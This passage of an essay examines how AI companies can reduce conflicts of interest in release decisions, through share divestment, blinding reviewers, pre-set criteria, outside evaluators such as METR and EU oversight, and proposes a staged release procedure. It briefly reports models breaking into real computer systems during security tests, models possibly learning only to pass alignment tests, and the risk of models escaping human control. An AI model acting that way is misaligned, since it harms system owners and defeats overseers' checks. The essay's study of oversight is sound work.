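The exchange could still cost her $6 million if the company's value later tripled, and she might have donated some of that money, as Carlsmith hoped to do with his equity. Skilled safety staff might also leave for research teams that still offered shares unless the company raised their salaries. People who accept cash may be more worried about AI, or less optimistic about the company, than those who leave. The company would then have replaced one source of bias with another, though probably a weaker one.

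Anthropic's staff may soon find it easier to sell their shares. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has filed the document American companies need before they offer shares to the public. But once the shares trade on an exchange, staff will also be able to watch the price respond to each release.

The evidence that divestment would make the lead's judgement fairer is indirect. Moore and colleagues found that agents on a fixed fee were still biased towards the side they worked for. If the head of product decides the lead's bonus and promotion, the lead still has a stake after selling her shares. A company that is serious about divestment would have someone with no responsibility for releases decide her pay. Unless it checks, it would also have to take her word that she has no private arrangement to profit from the company's success.

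### Blinding

A reviewer who doesn't know which verdict would help the company can't favour that verdict, whatever her stake. Medical researchers have measured how much this kind of knowledge affects judgements. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, reported in 1994, some neurologists knew which treatment each patient had received, and others examined the same patients without knowing. Those who knew saw an apparent benefit from one of the treatments, while the others saw none. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined 21 trials that had used both kinds of assessor and found that those who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by an average of 36 per cent.

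Physicists sometimes hide their results from themselves. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass with an apparatus whose exact angle he did not know, because he had asked his machinist not to tell him. He could not calculate his result or compare it with earlier ones until he had finished his corrections. Today physicists more often have a computer add a secret number to the data or shuffle the labels, then undo this once they have settled on a method of analysis. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended in 2015 that other sciences do the same.

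An AI company could shuffle the labels on its test results so that analysts don't know whether a run came from the new model or last year's. The analysts would then decide which runs to discard as faulty before they learned which decisions helped the release. The company could also hide the pass mark from the people who grade the model's answers, so that they can't aim for a score just below it.

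Blinding fails if reviewers recognise the model from its style or abilities. The company can check by asking them to guess which files come from the new model. If 10 of 20 files do, reviewers guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high suggests they can recognise the model. Disguising files takes time and removes details that a reviewer may need, such as how the company plans to deploy the model. Reviewers also have to trust whoever prepared the files not to leave out the worst results.

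### Criteria fixed before the results

Uhlmann and Cohen's participants stopped discriminating when they committed to hiring criteria first. Medical researchers have done something similar on a large scale by registering in advance the main outcome they will measure, a practice that began around 2000. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because other things changed too, such as the quality of the ordinary care that new treatments had to improve on.

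Registration also works only if somebody compares the published report with the registered plan. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, 58 had left out outcomes that the researchers had promised to report or added others without saying so.

Several AI developers now set "capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit evaluation group METR, found them in nine companies' policies. One such threshold took effect in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. With the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding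 each step. OpenAI was applying a rule it had set earlier, although announcing that a model is so capable also advertises it.

The rule still left OpenAI a good deal of discretion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds required reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It also describes OpenAI's use of safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. In September OpenAI had called rigorous safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that matching those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. A required review forces someone to write down an argument, which others can later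 criticise. But OpenAI's own staff gather the evidence, and OpenAI decides whether the argument is good enough.

Criteria can also be vague enough that people disagree about whether a model has met them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July.

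Changing a criterion is sometimes right. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei has defended the changes to Anthropic's policy as necessary for flexibility, and a threshold written two years ago may measure the wrong thing. A company can keep this flexibility without losing much credibility if it applies each change only from the next model onwards and publishes how the current model did under the old rule. If a company only ever loosens its thresholds, and does so shortly before a model would cross them, outsiders should stop treating them as commitments.

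### Outside review

METR's reviews of Anthropic are some of the best evidence of what outsiders can find. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

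In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict for METR in October. They assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

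In this review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, so they could judge the argument but had to take the company's word for the facts behind it. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version convinced them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say that its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. Even an unused veto can do harm, because reviewers may soften a criticism to get it published.

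The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still redact their work. It removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other developers to advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted evidence.

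Anthropic may have a good reason for the redactions, but because of them readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for a related reason that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. If researchers can't see the evidence, they also can't use it to develop better standards.

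Outside review can also help before the reviewers have said anything, because preparing material for them gives staff a reason to check it again. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), while staff were assembling material for METR in August, they found that the search had missed some transcripts, and that those transcripts contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first search could have missed the fourth incident without anyone being dishonest.

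### The reviewers' own motives

Outside reviewers have careers, friends and causes too. If the lead needs a reviewer because of her motives, the reviewer seems to need another reviewer, and so on without end. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people who work at those companies. Gyges thinks these ties would probably disqualify the evaluators under the rules for accountants, and points out that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

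Gyges is right that METR can't stop a release, and friendships could plausibly affect which questions its staff think to ask. But Gyges's conclusion is too strong. METR has published serious criticisms of Anthropic's evidence, which a reviewer with no independence probably wouldn't do. Because METR agreed with the company's conclusion each time, we can't tell from these reviews whether it would publicly oppose a release that Anthropic badly wanted.

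The regress would be a serious problem if a chain of reviewers needed an impartial person at the end of it. It doesn't, because biased people can catch each other's mistakes as long as they make different ones. Suppose that three reviewers each miss a serious danger 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 3%

Now suppose that in 20 per cent of cases the company's file leaves out the transcripts that reveal the danger, so that everyone misses it, and that in the remaining cases each reviewer misses it 12.5 per cent of the time. Each still misses 30 per cent of dangers overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). But the chance that all three miss one is now

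0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%

Hiring ten more reviewers would not bring this figure below 20 per cent. The company would do better to let one reviewer collect transcripts directly.

Later checks can also be easier than earlier ones. Judging whether a model is safe is very hard, but a second reviewer can check whether the first saw every transcript, and a journalist can check whether the company published the review on time. Each step makes an error harder to hide, even if nobody involved is more virtuous than the lead.

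Reviewers who are paid from the same source can make the same errors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which, for a random half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In 2013 the researchers reported that the new system had reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent, and that factories had responded by polluting less. They changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the central fund.

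Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture looks more like the old system. Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay directly for this work and that no customer has a larger deployment of Anthropic's coding tool than Accenture. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) also concedes that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, and Accenture will find it hard to meet the second condition while Anthropic is paying it.

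Competing developers can also rely too heavily on the same people. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR. Using four groups is better than using one, and the company's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how to settle disputes. But METR now examines both OpenAI and Anthropic, and had already assessed Google and Meta for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Working across companies lets METR's staff compare them and depend less on any one of them, but if METR's methods miss some kind of danger, they may miss it at every company it examines.

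A company's power to withdraw access also threatens an evaluator's independence. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to write a mild one. Access for a fixed term that the company can't end early would help, and so would a legal right of access.

The European Commission has had such a right since 2 August 2026, and a developer can't dismiss the Commission for an unwelcome finding. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

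The Commission still starts from what the developer tells it. It can evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk, but it has to know enough to ask for an evaluation. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though models can cause harm at that stage, as they did in Anthropic's security tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Act's requirements, mainly applies to released models and covers internal use only in some cases. Public officials also have stakes, but theirs differ from those of an AI company or a non-profit evaluator, so they are less likely to make the same errors.

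### A release decision for the safety lead

The lead's company could divide her original release decision among several people. The arrangement below combines the methods with the best evidence, though nobody has tested the combination.

| Stage | Who acts | What still depends on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the results | The lead and her testers write the release criteria, and an outside evaluator keeps a dated copy | That the criteria would stop a dangerous model |
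| Testing | Testers log every run, including repeats and discarded runs | That they tried hard to find dangerous abilities |
| Preparing the files | Two staff who have no vote disguise the results, and the evaluator compares them with the raw transcripts | That no relevant test took place outside the log |
| Judgement | Three reviewers without shares judge the files separately, at least one of them from outside | That they have not discussed the files or identified the model |
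| Decision | The company applies a rule it set in advance, which only the board can override in writing | That the board's stated reasons are its real ones |

The lead keeps most of her job but loses her vote. She knows more about the model than anyone on the panel, so she and her team choose the tests, and she writes the case for or against release. The panel records a first verdict before reading her case, so her argument can't influence that verdict. If the company needs her vote, it should exchange her shares for a diversified fund before she votes.

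Each reviewer receives six disguised files. One describes the new model, two describe the company's older models, and two describe competitors' released models, which the testers have put through the same tests. The sixth is a real file that the staff altered to include a known danger. If a reviewer clears the altered file, the company has someone else repeat that reviewer's work. The reviewers also guess which file describes the new model, so the company can tell over several releases whether the disguise is working.

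Requiring all three reviewers to approve would be simplest but would delay too many safe models. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe models, independently of the others, at least one will object to 27 per cent of them (1 − 0.9³). The company could instead let a single objection trigger one further test, which the objector must name. Two objections would block the release until the company changed the model or its safeguards.

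Suppose the new model fails most of the dangerous tasks, as before, and the testers suspect that it can do more. The criteria already require the team to spend another two weeks looking for an undiscovered dangerous ability if at least two of the five testers put the chance of one above 10 per cent. The team searches and finds nothing conclusive. Two reviewers then clear the file, but the third objects because the testers never gave the model the software tools that a real attacker would have. The company runs that test. The release goes ahead if the model fails the dangerous tasks again and stops if it succeeds.

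With this sequence, nobody has to determine whether the lead's shares influenced her. The shares may have made her too generous when she wrote the case for release, but the panel had already recorded its first verdicts, and the extra two weeks of testing did not depend on her.

The board can override the panel, because in an emergency a delay may be more dangerous than a release, such as when a new model fixes a serious security flaw in the one already in use. The board has to give its reasons in writing, and the outside evaluator may publish within 30 days that an override took place, whatever the company redacts. Board members with shares above the recusal limit can't vote on the override. If that leaves too few voting members, the company needs more directors without shares.

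All this might add several weeks to a major release and would take up the time of people with rare skills. A company could reasonably use a shorter version for small updates, provided someone outside the product team decides which updates are small. It would also have to pay the outside reviewers, ideally through a fund shared with other developers, and appoint them for a fixed term of perhaps three years so it can't dismiss them over one verdict.

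After about ten releases, the board and the evaluator should compare the panel's verdicts with what the models later did. They should also record how often the procedure delayed a release, how often the board overrode it, and whether the reviewers who objected were offered a second term. If every override favoured release and the objectors have all been replaced, later reviewers will have learned what the company wants, and their approval will be little better as evidence than the lead's original assurance.
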